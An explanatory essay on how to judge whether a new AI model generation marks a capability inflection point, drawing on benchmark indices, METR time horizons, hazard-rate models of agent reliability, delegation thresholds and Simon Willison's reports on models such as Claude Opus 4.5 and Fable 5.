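# Capability inflection points in AI: how to tell whether a new model generation makes earlier systems obsolete

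## What counts as a capability inflection point

A capability inflection point is a release, or a short run of releases, after which AI systems seem able to do markedly more than before. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) used the phrase on 4 January about two language models released weeks earlier, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2. He wrote that the models had improved incrementally, but in a way that "tips across an invisible capability line", so that they could suddenly solve many much harder programming problems.

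Other programmers agreed, and some put it more strongly. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy wrote, in a post that Willison (2026) reproduced that February, that coding agents (programs in which a language model writes, runs and corrects code over many steps) "basically didn't work before December and basically work since". The date is approximate, since Willison puts the change in November and his tag for posts about it names GPT-5.1, not GPT-5.2. Still, the claim is definite enough to be true or false. Whether it is true depends on what kind of threshold the models crossed, which matters to forecasters because each kind implies a different future.

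### Jumps, slopes and thresholds

When people call a model such as Claude Opus 4.5 an inflection point, they mean only that something important changed. The mathematical meaning is narrower and fits AI progress badly. In mathematics, an inflection point is where a smooth curve switches between bending upward and bending downward. Exponential growth always bends upward, so it has no inflection point. An S-shaped curve has one in the middle, where growth is fastest and begins to slow, but people who apply the term to Claude Opus 4.5 don't mean that progress has begun to slow. At least three kinds of change can lead people to use the term in its everyday sense.

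Suppose the best model's score on a test has been rising by 2 points a quarter. The numbers below are invented. The last column projects each pattern two years ahead.

| | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Q5 | Q6 | Q14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level jump | 100 | 102 | 104 | 111 | 113 | 115 | 131 |
| Slope change | 100 | 102 | 104 | 108 | 112 | 116 | 148 |
| Usefulness threshold (at 105) | 100 | 102 | 104 | 106 | 108 | 110 | 126 |

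A level jump is a one-off gain above the earlier trend, after which progress continues at the old pace. For example, a score that had been rising by 2 points a quarter rises by 7 in the fourth quarter, then by 2 a quarter again. A forecaster can account for this by raising the old projection by 5 points from the fourth quarter on and keeping the same slope.

A slope change is a lasting change in how fast scores rise. Suppose scores rise by 2 points a quarter through the third quarter and by 4 points a quarter after that. A projection based on the old pace is 2 points too low in the fourth quarter and 22 points too low in the fourteenth, and the error keeps growing. Analysts look for such a change by fitting a trend line whose slope can change at some date, called the breakpoint. The slope ratio is the pace after the breakpoint divided by the pace before it, which is 2 in this example.

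A usefulness threshold is the level of reliability above which handing a task to a model saves the user effort. Below it, checking and repairing the model's work takes more effort than it saves. Models can cross this threshold without any unusual change in their scores. If it corresponds to a score of 105, the models from the first three quarters are of no use to the user and the fourth quarter's model is very useful, although it improved by the same 2 points as the others. The threshold varies with the person and the task. Someone who can quickly tell whether an answer is right can tolerate more wrong ones.

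In all three rows, the fourth-quarter model passes 105, so a user with that threshold would report the same astonishment each time. That report alone can't show which row matches reality. One good score can't either, because a score of 108 might be a small jump or the first quarter of a doubled pace, and telling these apart takes later scores and a statistical test.

Willison's own words best fit the bottom row, the usefulness threshold, because he wrote of incremental improvement crossing a line. He came close to defining that threshold in a May 2026 talk, *The last six months in LLMs in five minutes* (Willison, 2026), when he described coding agents as having gone from "often-work to mostly-work", to the point where a programmer could use them daily without spending most of the time fixing their mistakes.

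### What the scores measure

In practice, scores come from benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, with a rule for marking them, that people use to compare models. The frontier is the best performance any model has reached by a given date.

Benchmarks become less useful as models improve. In data published by the research organisation Epoch AI, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 92% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and 1% on a set of mock competition problems. GSM8K therefore had almost no room left to measure improvement, while the competition problems could barely distinguish one weak model from another. Epoch AI estimates that a typical benchmark is useful for one to three years, which is too short to show whether a long-term trend has changed.

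Its remedy is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score per model estimated from many benchmarks, 41 of them in Epoch AI's description of mid-2026. The index comes from a statistical model with one central formula:

performance(m, b) = σ(α_b [C_m − D_b])

C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α_b is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. The fitting procedure estimates both capabilities and difficulties from the scores of models tested on several of the same benchmarks, which puts old, easy tests and new, hard ones on the same scale.

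The ECI scale is arbitrary, so a single value, or a slope in points per year, means nothing by itself. Epoch AI set the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, and 150 to GPT-5, released in August 2025. Those two models scored 7% and 87% on the competition problems, and 1% and 25% on FrontierMath, a much harder mathematics benchmark. Differences between models are meaningful, since Epoch AI intends a 10-point gain to be as impressive at the top of the scale as at the bottom. Ratios of slopes are also meaningful, which makes the ECI a natural measure for detecting a change in the pace of progress.

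It also has weaknesses. Developers can inflate a model's score by tuning the model to well-known benchmarks, a highly specialised model can score low despite being very good in its field, and old scores shift slightly whenever new data are added to the fit. Anthropic computes its own version, the AECI, which adds internal benchmarks. AECI scores are not comparable with the public ones.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures capability in working time instead. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is how long skilled people need for tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing. As Fox explains in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, researchers time human experts on tasks that last from a few seconds to many hours, estimate how a model's chance of success falls as the human time grows, and then read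 off the human time at which that chance is 50%. Reading the same curve at 80% gives the 80% time horizon, which is shorter. The 2025 paper put the 50% horizon of OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes, and found that the horizon of frontier models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* addresses the most common misreadings of the time horizon. A two-hour horizon means that the model is expected to succeed about half the time on tasks that take people two hours. AI agents usually finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do. The 50% success rate is an average, and a model's success rate on a single task can be very different. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another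 third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come mostly from skilled contractors who were new to the problem, and an employee who knows the project would often be quicker. The tasks are mainly self-contained software problems that a computer can mark, and they are tidier than most paid work. METR calls its measurements above 16 hours unreliable because its current set of tasks cannot support them.

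Each horizon also measures a model together with its harness, the software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions. Anthropic's Claude Code, for example, is a harness for programming. METR chooses a suitable harness for each model before running the main test, so a longer horizon can in principle reflect improvements in both the model and the harness.

When Epoch AI launched the ECI, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to one doubling of the time horizon. As long as that rate holds, linear growth on the index means exponential growth in the time horizon. Progress that looks steady to an analyst watching the index may well seem to be speeding up to a user who sees models go from one-hour tasks to two, four and then eight-hour tasks. A slope change in the time horizon therefore has to mean a change in the doubling time, because otherwise every period of exponential growth would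 count as an inflection point from start to finish.

Neither measure shows when a model becomes useful to a particular user. METR publishes time horizons at 50% and 80% success rates, but not at 99%. Measuring a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, including very short ones. There is also no published figure for a user who needs an agent to be right 19 times in 20.

### Four meanings of "obsolete"

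People who announce a new era tend to call earlier models obsolete. "Obsolete" has four meanings, and a model can be obsolete in any one sense without being obsolete in the others.

In the strictest sense, a model is obsolete when another outperforms it on every task at the same price or less. The software writer Drew Breunig, whom Willison (2026) quoted in August, recalled that new models normally came close to this, arriving at the same price or cheaper and covering up most of the problems users had with the last one. More recent cases are less clear. Anthropic sells a line of large models named Fable alongside its Opus line. According to TechRadar's *‘It feels like working with another staff-level engineer’*, the company says that Fable 5.2 is more accurate than Opus 5.5 on almost every benchmark task and uses fewer paid-for tokens (the units of text by which suppliers charge). If so,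 Opus 5.5 is close to obsolete in the strict sense. Yet Anthropic still recommends it as the everyday model, and the newsletter writer thezvi, in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, judges that Fable 5.2 will not be appreciably better for most purposes. Users whose work both models can do could go back to Opus 5.5 without hardship, even if Fable 5.2 scores higher on other tasks.

Felt obsolescence is a user's judgement that going back to an earlier model would be a serious loss. Users can feel this way about a model that is still selling well. In October, Willison (2026) described a company that gives its coding agents great autonomy, which Fable 5 and then Fable 5.1 had made possible. For this company, Opus 5.5 "doesn't quite hack it", although it was a recent model and Anthropic continued to recommend it for most work. The company's judgement may be correct for its own purposes and still be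 no guide for other customers.

Displacement is the measured fall in use of an earlier model after a new one appears, and it can happen without users judging the new model to be better. In November 2025, as Willison noted at the time, OpenAI made GPT-5.1-Codex-Max the default in its Codex coding tools in place of GPT-5.1-Codex. Anyone who left the setting alone changed models that day without having compared the two. A better model can also arrive without replacing the earlier one. Breunig found Fable "incredible", but he and his colleagues began to divide their work between models because Fable was so expensive and Opus was good enough for much of the code. Fable's higher price means this does not count as outperformance under the strict definition, which includes a price condition to exclude such cases.

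Suppliers decide when to withdraw a model, and the decision may have little to do with how good the model is. When OpenAI released GPT-5.1 Pro, it gave the three-month-old GPT-5 Pro another 90 days before retirement. Suppliers can also restrict access to their best models. When Fable 5 launched in June 2026, Willison reported that Anthropic's subscription plans would include it only until 22 June, after which it would cost extra. Subscribers were due to lose included access to the strongest model on their plan without getting a better one in its place.

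When a supplier withdraws a model, it also becomes harder to check claims that the model was hopeless, because outsiders can no longer run new comparisons with its successor. When METR (2026) moved to a larger set of tasks, it re-estimated the horizons of only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before, for several reasons, including that some were no longer publicly available.

### The argument for a new era

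Set out in full, the reasoning from a striking release to a new era has four premises:

1. The release makes new tasks worth delegating.
2. Users revise their sense of what is possible.
3. The revision reflects the model, and not its interface, price or publicity.
4. The old trend is therefore a poor guide to what comes next.

Each can fail while the others stand, so each needs evidence of its own.

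Some tasks first became worth delegating to AI in the winter of 2025–26. Paul Ford, a writer who once ran a software consultancy and priced its projects, had cleaned up a large, awkward data set for a friend. In his New York Times essay, excerpted by Willison, he estimated that he would once have charged $350,000 for the job. Ford called the results of such work flawed but credible, which is about what one would expect just above a usefulness threshold. A release can also advance the frontier without making any new tasks worth delegating for a particular user, as thezvi's verdict on Fable 5.2 and ordinary work suggests.

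Users' expectations of AI do not change in step with its capabilities. Max Woolf, who introduced himself as a sceptic about coding agents, revised his view after trying them on a series of increasingly difficult projects. He ended up having them rebuild much of scikit-learn, a standard Python library for machine learning, in another programming language, a plan he admitted would normally be arrogant. But users can be slow to notice an improvement. Willison said that the November improvement took a little while to become clear, and that many people tried the new agents only over the holidays. Users can also expect too much. He admitted to a run of wildly ambitious holiday projects, quite a few of which he has since quietly retired.

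Whether the model itself caused the improvement is harder to determine. Fowler (2026), in *November Inflection*, accepts that the month was important, but describes the key moment as Opus 4.5 coupled with the Claude Code harness, and adds that the Christmas break gave busy people a couple of weeks to try the new models. Willison says that OpenAI and Anthropic had spent most of 2025 training their models to write better code, especially when paired with their own harnesses. Sometimes either the model or the harness can provide the same ability. OpenAI trained GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to prune the history of a long task so that it could continue beyond the amount of text a model can take in at once. Willison pointed out that Claude Code already did a version of this by summarising earlier turns automatically.

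The division of credit hardly matters to someone who only wants the code written, but it matters a good deal to a forecaster, because a holiday will not make the next model any better, and a better harness may improve old models as well as new ones. Publicity also makes the evidence harder to judge. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by thezvi, quotes a statement from Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code at Anthropic, that he uninstalled his code editor after Opus 4.5 because he had noticed he no longer used it. Cherny is well placed to know, but he works for the company that sells the model.

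Even if the new tasks, the revised expectations and the model's share in them are all genuine, that does not mean the old trend has failed. In the invented series with a threshold at 105, a user gains new tasks in the fourth quarter and rightly credits the model, yet the old trend predicts every later score exactly. Karpathy's remark is compatible with that series. He denied that the change had been "progress as usual", but he was describing programming, which can change abruptly while scores climb at their usual rate. Anyone who argues from the trend therefore has to say which quantity it tracks. A projection of how many tasks programmers would hand to agents could have been badly wrong that winter while a projection of benchmark scores remained accurate.

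The old trend can also break without users remarking on it. Fox reads METR's chart as two trends, with the doubling time falling from around seven months to around three and a half during 2024. He suggests that one explanation is the arrival of reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* says only that the trend may have accelerated since 2024. If Fox is right, the pace changed about a year before Willison's invisible line, and a forecaster who waited for programmers to report a change would have used the wrong doubling time for that year.

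## Why steady improvement can produce a sudden change for users

Users can report a break while the old trend holds, the reverse of Fox's case, even if the model is not unusual. Small errors compound over a long task, so a small drop in the error rate can greatly change the result. Users also have to make a yes-or-no decision about whether to hand the task over.

### How small gains compound

Suppose that a task has n steps and that a model gets each one right with probability p, whatever happened at the other steps. Suppose also that any mistake ruins the result. The model then completes the task with probability

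p × p × … × p = p^n

For a 50-step task, a per-step success rate of 95% gives an overall success rate of 8%, while 98% gives 36% and 99% gives 61%. A benchmark of single steps would show a rise from 95% to 99%, with only one point of that coming from the last improvement. For a user who needs all 50 steps, the model would go from nearly always failing to succeeding more often than not.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turned the formula round to ask how long a task a model can complete at a chosen success rate s. The answer, in steps, is

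H = ln(s) / ln(p)

At a success rate of 50%, this gives a task length of about 14 steps when p is 0.95, 34 when it is 0.98, 69 when it is 0.99 and 693 when it is 0.999. Once errors are rare, halving the error rate doubles the task length. Raising accuracy from 99% to 99.5% therefore lengthens the task by the same factor as raising it from 98% to 99%, although the gain in accuracy is half as large. Task length can keep doubling while single-step accuracy improves by less and less, so Sinha and colleagues warn that short-task benchmarks may give an illusion of slowing progress.

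The formula assumes that p stays constant and that a model never corrects itself. Sinha and colleagues tested real models by giving them a list that paired common five-letter words with numbers, naming a word at each turn, and asking for the running total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge. All but the smallest models were almost perfect at the first step, but even the best model tested, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error.

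Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues altered the record of earlier turns. When the record had no errors, models with more than 200 billion parameters stayed close to perfect for 100 turns. The more errors the researchers planted in it, the more mistakes the same models made, an effect they call self-conditioning. Larger models still showed this effect, but Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not, even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong.

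So the steps are not independent for models that answer directly, and p^n overestimates their success if p comes from the first step. The result also suggests that a training method that removes a shared cause of failure can produce a real break. It can let models complete longer tasks of many kinds at once, while one-step scores hardly move because they were already near the top. In a separate test, Sinha and colleagues measured how many steps a reasoning model could complete in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 completed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. These models are from 2025 and the task was artificial. The researchers describe success on it as necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work.

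### Do agents fail at a constant rate?

Nobody can easily count the steps in a real programming job. The Oxford researcher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, used the time a person would need instead. He proposed that an agent has a constant hazard, which means the same chance of failing in each human-minute of the task, provided it has not failed already. Its success rate on a task of length t is then

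S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

where h is the agent's half-life. This is the same quantity as METR's 50% time horizon. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, so an agent with a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work has a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

If the hazard is constant, the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon about a seventh, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. METR had estimated Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizons at 59 minutes for 50% success and 15 minutes for 80%. That ratio is about a quarter, which Ord thought close enough to a third given the noise in the data. He took the overall fit as indirect evidence that the tasks are chains of subtasks, where failing any one can fail the whole task, and that agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes. People did better on long tasks than a constant hazard implies.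 They succeeded about 50% of the time at an hour and a half and still more than 20% of the time at 12 hours, where a constant hazard would have meant about 6%.

In January 2026, Hamilton (2026) fitted METR's data with a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution:

S(t) = exp(−(t/λ)^κ)

Here λ sets the timescale and κ sets the shape. A κ of 1 gives Ord's constant hazard, and a lower κ means the risk of failure falls as the task goes on. Hamilton found a κ below 1 for every model, with values between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best ones, and about 0.37 for people. Within two weeks, Ord accepted in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that the constant rate is probably wrong, and put the usual κ for agents at about 0.6.

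If the hazard falls during a task, the change users see would be more gradual. Under a constant hazard, one doubling of the time horizon raises a 36% success rate on a task to 61%. With a κ of 0.6, the same improvement needs about 1.7 doublings. At METR's original pace of one doubling every seven months, that would take about a year instead of seven months.

A hazard rate that falls over the course of a task would put high reliability further off. An agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours would have a 99% horizon of about nine minutes if the hazard rate were constant, but about half a minute under a Weibull curve with a κ of 0.6. Neither figure is very trustworthy, because the data provide little evidence about such high success rates. Hamilton compared the Weibull curve with the logistic curve that METR uses and found that each was the better fit for seven of the language models. Yet Ord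 points out that the Weibull curve gives a 99% horizon only a twentieth as long as METR's, and he calls the horizons at that level "deeply uncertain".

A more basic objection to reading κ as a fact about how agents work is that METR's curve combines tasks of different difficulty, and a mixture can show a falling hazard when no single task has one. Suppose an agent has a half-life of one hour on half of the tasks and four hours on the other half. It succeeds on 28% of four-hour tasks. If the combined hazard were constant, it would succeed on 8% of eight-hour tasks (28% squared), but it succeeds on 13%, because almost all its successes at that length come from the easier half. An analyst who saw only the combined figures would conclude that the agent became less likely to fail as it went along. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote to his original paper.

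Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that the problem is general. If METR's curve is shallow enough, a mixture of tasks with constant hazards and a mixture of tasks with rising hazards can each produce it exactly, so measuring the curve better cannot show whether the hazards are constant or rising. Repeated runs of the same task can help, because two runs of one task tend to succeed or fail together when tasks of equal length differ greatly in difficulty.

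Zhao found no clear evidence of a falling hazard for any model in the repeated runs in METR's public data. In the older of two data releases, the estimates suggested a rising hazard for all five models with horizons of at least 100 minutes. The results from the newer release were less clear. When Zhao kept only the tasks on which METR had timed people directly, he could not confidently identify a rising hazard for any of the ten strongest models. The method also relies on assumptions that cannot be tested with the data, including that a long task behaves like a short one continued for longer. The paper is a single-author preprint, and Zhao states that AI assistants did much of the mathematics and drafted the text.

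Zhao's objection matters to users because someone who delegates the same kind of job every week depends on the curve for that job, which may be much steeper than the average over METR's tasks. In Zhao's model, the median estimate for the strongest models in the newer data implies a shape of about 2 for a single task. With that shape, a new model that doubled the horizon by improving evenly on everything would raise the success rate on a job from 36% to 78%, compared with 61% under a constant hazard. Hamilton's curve may therefore describe the average fairly well and still understate how abruptly a particular job becomes possible.

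### When delegation pays

A higher success rate changes what a user does only if it changes the answer to a practical question: is it quicker to delegate the task or to do it oneself? Let T be the time the user would need alone, B the time to brief the model, C the time to check its work, s the success rate and F the time lost on a failure. Delegating saves time on average when

B + C + (1 − s) × F < T

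Rearranged, this gives the usefulness threshold:

s > 1 − (T − B − C) / F

Suppose a job takes a person 60 minutes to do alone, or 20 minutes to brief an AI system and check its work. A failure adds 90 minutes, say 30 to discover and undo the damage and 60 to do the job. Delegating then saves time on average only if the system's success rate is above 1 − 40/90, or about 56%. If the job has 50 steps, the compounding formula gives the following results.

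| Accuracy per step | Success on the job | Expected minutes if delegated | Minutes saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 8% | 103 | −43 |
| 98% | 36% | 77 | −17 |
| 99% | 61% | 56 | 4 |
| 99.5% | 78% | 40 | 20 |
| 99.9% | 95% | 24 | 36 |

The sensible decision reverses between the second and third rows. At 98% accuracy the user should always do the job alone, but at 99% they should always delegate it, so a one-point gain raises use of the model for this job from zero to 100%.

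The benefit grows more gradually. At the threshold the user saves nothing, and at 99% only about four minutes. The large savings come later, from gains per step that look even smaller. A user who says that a new model has transformed the working day is probably well past the threshold, or has passed it on many jobs at once.

The threshold also depends heavily on how much time a failure takes to fix. If the user can spot a bad result immediately and then only has to spend 60 minutes doing the job alone, the threshold falls to 33%, and the model with 98% accuracy per step is already just worth using. If failures tend to go unnoticed and take ten hours to fix, the threshold rises to 93%. Two colleagues could therefore disagree about the same model on jobs of the same length, and both could be right. A better harness can also reverse the decision without any change in the model. If it cuts the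 time for briefing and checking from 20 minutes to 10, the threshold in the original example falls from 56% to 44%.

When a run fails, the user can also try again, but the new run is likely to fail too. Zhao cites an analysis by Nguyen and Fithian, which found that in 83% of cases all of a model's runs at one of METR's tasks had the same outcome. If the runs had been independent, the figure would have been about 60%. This consistency helps users who learn which jobs a model can do, because they can delegate only those and get a success rate well above the average.

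Delegating work to an AI saves no time if briefing it and checking its output take as long as doing the work, however often it succeeds. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) describes groups of coding agents that the two researchers set to work on open-ended problems in optimisation and physical science. Within weeks the agents had written more than the researchers could review. The researchers estimate that a full review would take them months, though they had found no major scientific error in the part they had checked. In a survey of 637 scientists that they cite, 46% of those whose work AI had made quicker lost over a quarter of the time saved to checking its output. For work of this kind, the next threshold may depend more on faster checking than on a more accurate model.

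### Emergent abilities and all-or-nothing scoring

Researchers have argued about a similar effect since 2022. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, and concluded that extrapolating from smaller models' performance is not enough to predict such abilities. If most important abilities were like this, past scores would give little warning of what a larger model could do.

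Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that many of these jumps came from how researchers marked the tests. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes the simplest case. As a model gets larger, its underlying score rises smoothly, but the test awards a mark only above a certain level, so the mark jumps from 0 to 1 when the score passes that level.

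Compounding can also make steady improvement look sudden when a test accepts only a complete answer. A model that gets each digit of a ten-digit number right 80% of the time will get the whole number right 11% of the time, if its errors are independent. At 95% per digit, it will get the whole number right 60% of the time. Its score would rise by 15 points on a test that gives marks for each digit, but by 49 points on an all-or-nothing test. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) recounts that Schaeffer and his colleagues found mostly smooth curves when they replotted earlier results with continuous measures. They accepted that some discontinuities might be genuine.

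Later studies have found some sudden changes that still appear when performance is measured differently. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) compares models by their pre-training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. On two sets of multiple-choice exam questions, MMLU and C-Eval, performance began to improve only after the loss fell below a certain threshold. The same threshold appeared when the researchers measured the probability a model gave to the correct choice instead of marking answers right or wrong. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* reports that several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary, changed abruptly at the same time during training. This is evidence that sudden changes are not purely a result of how models are scored, but it comes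 from small models.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of models, concludes that the choice of measure explains some reported cases of sudden improvement but not others. One of its examples is the induction head, a component that lets a model continue a repeated sequence by finding what followed last time. In the models that Olsson and colleagues studied in 2022, induction heads formed within a short stretch of training, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. In the same stretch, the models became sharply better at using earlier text, while their overall loss showed only a small bump. A possible explanation is that models learn many separate abilities, each perhaps abruptly, but at different times because some are useful for more of the training text than others, so overall loss can still fall smoothly.

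A model's behaviour can change abruptly even when its internals change gradually. Barez and colleagues describe controlled experiments in which many components improved gradually but their combined effect was sharp. They consider it an open question which jumps in behaviour reflect a real change of mechanism. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) notes another proposed explanation for such jumps, that larger models get steadily better at using the examples in a prompt.

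These studies compare models of different sizes, or one model at different points in training, not successive products. Users see only finished models, so they cannot tell whether an ability appeared in the last week of training or grew over several months. Evidence of genuine emergence therefore makes a sudden change between two releases more plausible in general, but it does not show that any particular release contained one.

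Even if a jump is an artefact of scoring, users may experience it in full, because many of them, like the test, give no credit for partly correct work. A program with 49 of its 50 steps right may not run, and a proof with one false step fails. These users get the full gain from 36% to 61%, even though accuracy per step rose by only one point. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) relays a related argument that a jump on a continuous measure can matter in practice if it takes performance from below a baseline to above it. For someone deciding whether to delegate, the baseline is doing the work alone. Other users can benefit from partly correct work. An editor can fix a few bad paragraphs in a draft and keep the rest, so the draft's value rises roughly in line with its quality.

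*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) raises the question of whether an ability should count as emergent if it appears suddenly under pass-or-fail marking but gradually under a finer score. A user with an all-or-nothing standard has good reason to say yes, since the ability is newly usable. The finer score is more useful to a forecaster. In the 50-step example, anyone tracking accuracy per step could have worked out in advance that delegation would become worthwhile at 98.8%. The change is still sudden for the user, but it isn't grounds for concluding that the pace of progress has changed.

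### How release timing creates jumps

Users experience progress one model at a time, so steady improvement looks more sudden when the models they compare were released further apart. On Epoch AI's index, the frontier has recently risen by about 15 points a year. At that pace, two frontier models released two years apart differ by 30 points, and two released six weeks apart differ by less than 2. If 5 points still correspond to one doubling of the time horizon, as they roughly did when the index began, the horizon becomes 64 times as long over two years and about 27% longer over six weeks.

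For the 50-step job, again assuming a constant hazard, these figures imply that a user who tried it when the success rate was 8% and came back two years later would find a rate of 96%. Another user who tested a new model every six weeks would see the same improvement spread over about 17 releases, none of which added more than 9 percentage points. The second user would have a better record of the improvement and be much less surprised by it. This may partly explain GPT-5's muted reception, since it followed a string of intermediate models.

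The gap also depends on how often users test new models. Gusev and Bernal Neira obtained some of their results with GPT-5.6 Sol nearly two months after its release, and they remark that models could do this work before they noticed. People who have written off a tool have a reason not to keep testing it, because failed trials take time. In the delegation example, each trial of the model with 98% accuracy per step wastes 17 minutes on average. A sensible user will therefore try only occasionally and see a larger jump when a trial finally succeeds.

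Release timing can also mislead people who look at scores. If a developer improves its models steadily but skips two releases, a chart of its products' scores will show a flat stretch followed by a step, which looks just like a level jump. A chart of the best score from any developer is less prone to this, because competitors usually release something in the meantime. But it can still happen when one developer is far ahead and holds a model back.

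### Why the total should be smoother

A sudden change for one user on one job does not imply a sudden change in how much work people hand to AI. If a very large number of jobs had thresholds spread evenly across 60 points of the index, a gain of 15 points a year would make a quarter of them worth delegating each year, or about 3% with each six-week step. The total would rise in nearly a straight line, even though each job changed abruptly. If all the thresholds instead lay within 2 points of one another, a single release could take the total from none of the jobs to all of them.

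The change should reach different users at widely different times. In the example above, changing only the cost of a failure moved the threshold from 33% to 93%, and jobs also differ in length. Differences in required reliability add years to the range. Ord calculated that, with a constant hazard and a horizon that doubles every seven months, the 80% horizon reaches any given length about one year after the 50% horizon does, and the 99% horizon about four years after. At the faster pace that Fox reads from METR's chart, these delays would be about half as long. If the hazard fell during a task, they would be longer. A programmer who can tolerate one failure in five should therefore see the change well before an engineer who can tolerate only one in a hundred, even if their tasks take equally long.

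So when many people do report a change at once, something has probably made them cross their thresholds together. They may do similar work. Programmers, for example, use many of the same tools and can check results quickly with automated tests, so their thresholds may lie closer together than those of, say, lawyers and laboratory scientists. An update to a popular harness can reduce briefing and checking time for all its users on the same day. A price cut can make a model worth using, all at once, for people who had found it too expensive. A developer can also remove a weakness that had been causing errors in many different tasks. In the experiments by Sinha and colleagues, reasoning seems to have removed self-conditioning in this way.

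Each of these moves many people past their thresholds at the same time. Holidays and publicity instead lead many people to try the tools at the same time. Users whose thresholds were passed at various points over the previous half-year may then all report the change in the same week, and their reports will look like evidence of a single jump in capability. Giving the same jobs to the older models that people had been ignoring can help distinguish the two explanations. The older models should mostly fail if many thresholds really were crossed at once, but many of them should succeed if only the attention was sudden.

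## What users report, and how far the reports can be trusted

Users rarely give an older model the kind of work they have just given a new one. Simon Willison did so by accident, as he described in *Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult* (2025). He spent the weekend before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 using a preview of the model on sqlite-utils, one of his open-source projects. Opus 4.5 did most of the work on an update that added about 2,000 lines of code and removed nearly 1,200. His access expired on Sunday evening with a few jobs left, so he went back to the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 and "kept on working at the same pace".

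Six weeks later he called Opus 4.5 part of an inflection point, and a year later he counted it as the first of three. He dates his posts and admits when a release has not impressed him, so readers can check what evidence he had each time his judgement changed.

### How Willison changed his mind

On release day, Willison wrote that he could not say with confidence that his tasks had brought out a meaningful difference between Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5. A few tasks could hardly have done so. If Sonnet 4.5 completed 60% of such tasks and Opus 4.5 completed 80%, Sonnet 4.5 would still complete three in a row 22% of the time. Willison would need to give each model about 80 tasks to have an 80% chance of detecting that gap with a standard statistical test.

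Harder tasks would have separated the models faster, but newer models had solved, one by one, the tasks he used to collect because they were just too hard for the best models. He asked developers to publish prompts that had failed on their previous model and worked on the new one. When he knew of an old failure, the improvement was obvious to him. For example, he knew that earlier models could not produce usable infographics, and Google's new image generator, Nano Banana Pro, could.

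Willison published his "invisible capability line" note on 4 January 2026, 41 days after the release, and did not name in it any of the harder problems that the models could now solve. The posts he collected about the change (Willison, 2026) include a success from December, when GPT-5.2 helped him translate an HTML parser from Python to JavaScript in four and a half hours. He said this worked beyond his expectations, but that is weaker evidence than success on a task that an earlier model had tried and failed.

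On the anniversary of the Opus 4.5 release, *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months* (Willison, 2026) reviewed the whole year. The table lists what he recorded for each claimed inflection point.

| Claimed break | Earlier failure | Model that succeeded | Time from release to his first report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable coding agents | Everyday jobs in Claude Code needed frequent correction | Opus 4.5 (also GPT-5.1 models in Codex) | 41 days |
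| Solving a problem from a goal and a set of tools | None named | Fable 5 | A few days |
| 3D modelling and enjoyable games | Two dull games in August | Opus 5.5 | 28 days |
| Possibly, building any software the user can describe | None named | Fable 5.2 | Undecided |

The only failure he cited for coding agents was general, and he described it a year later. He wrote that Opus 4.5 was the first model he had used in Claude Code that usually got things right, and that before it he had corrected the agent too often for it to clearly save time. This is hard to reconcile with the Sunday evening when Sonnet 4.5 kept up. The difference may have become visible only over hundreds of jobs, or he may remember it as larger than it was. His view of GPT-5.1 also improved with time. On 13 November 2025 he tried his usual informal test, asking for a drawing of a pelican riding a bicycle, and thought the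 results looked worse than GPT-5's, though this is a poor test of coding. He now credits the GPT-5.1 models with making Codex reliably useful to him.

Users were much quicker to recognize Fable 5's abilities. On 11 June, within days of its release, Willison described how it had investigated a display fault in the Safari browser by building its own screenshot tool and a small server to collect error messages. He later gave Opus 5.5 and then Fable 5.2 access to five microphones in a room full of boxes, and it located the source of a mysterious beep to within about 40 cm. Neither account includes an attempt by an earlier model, so they show what the new models can do but not when models became able to do it.

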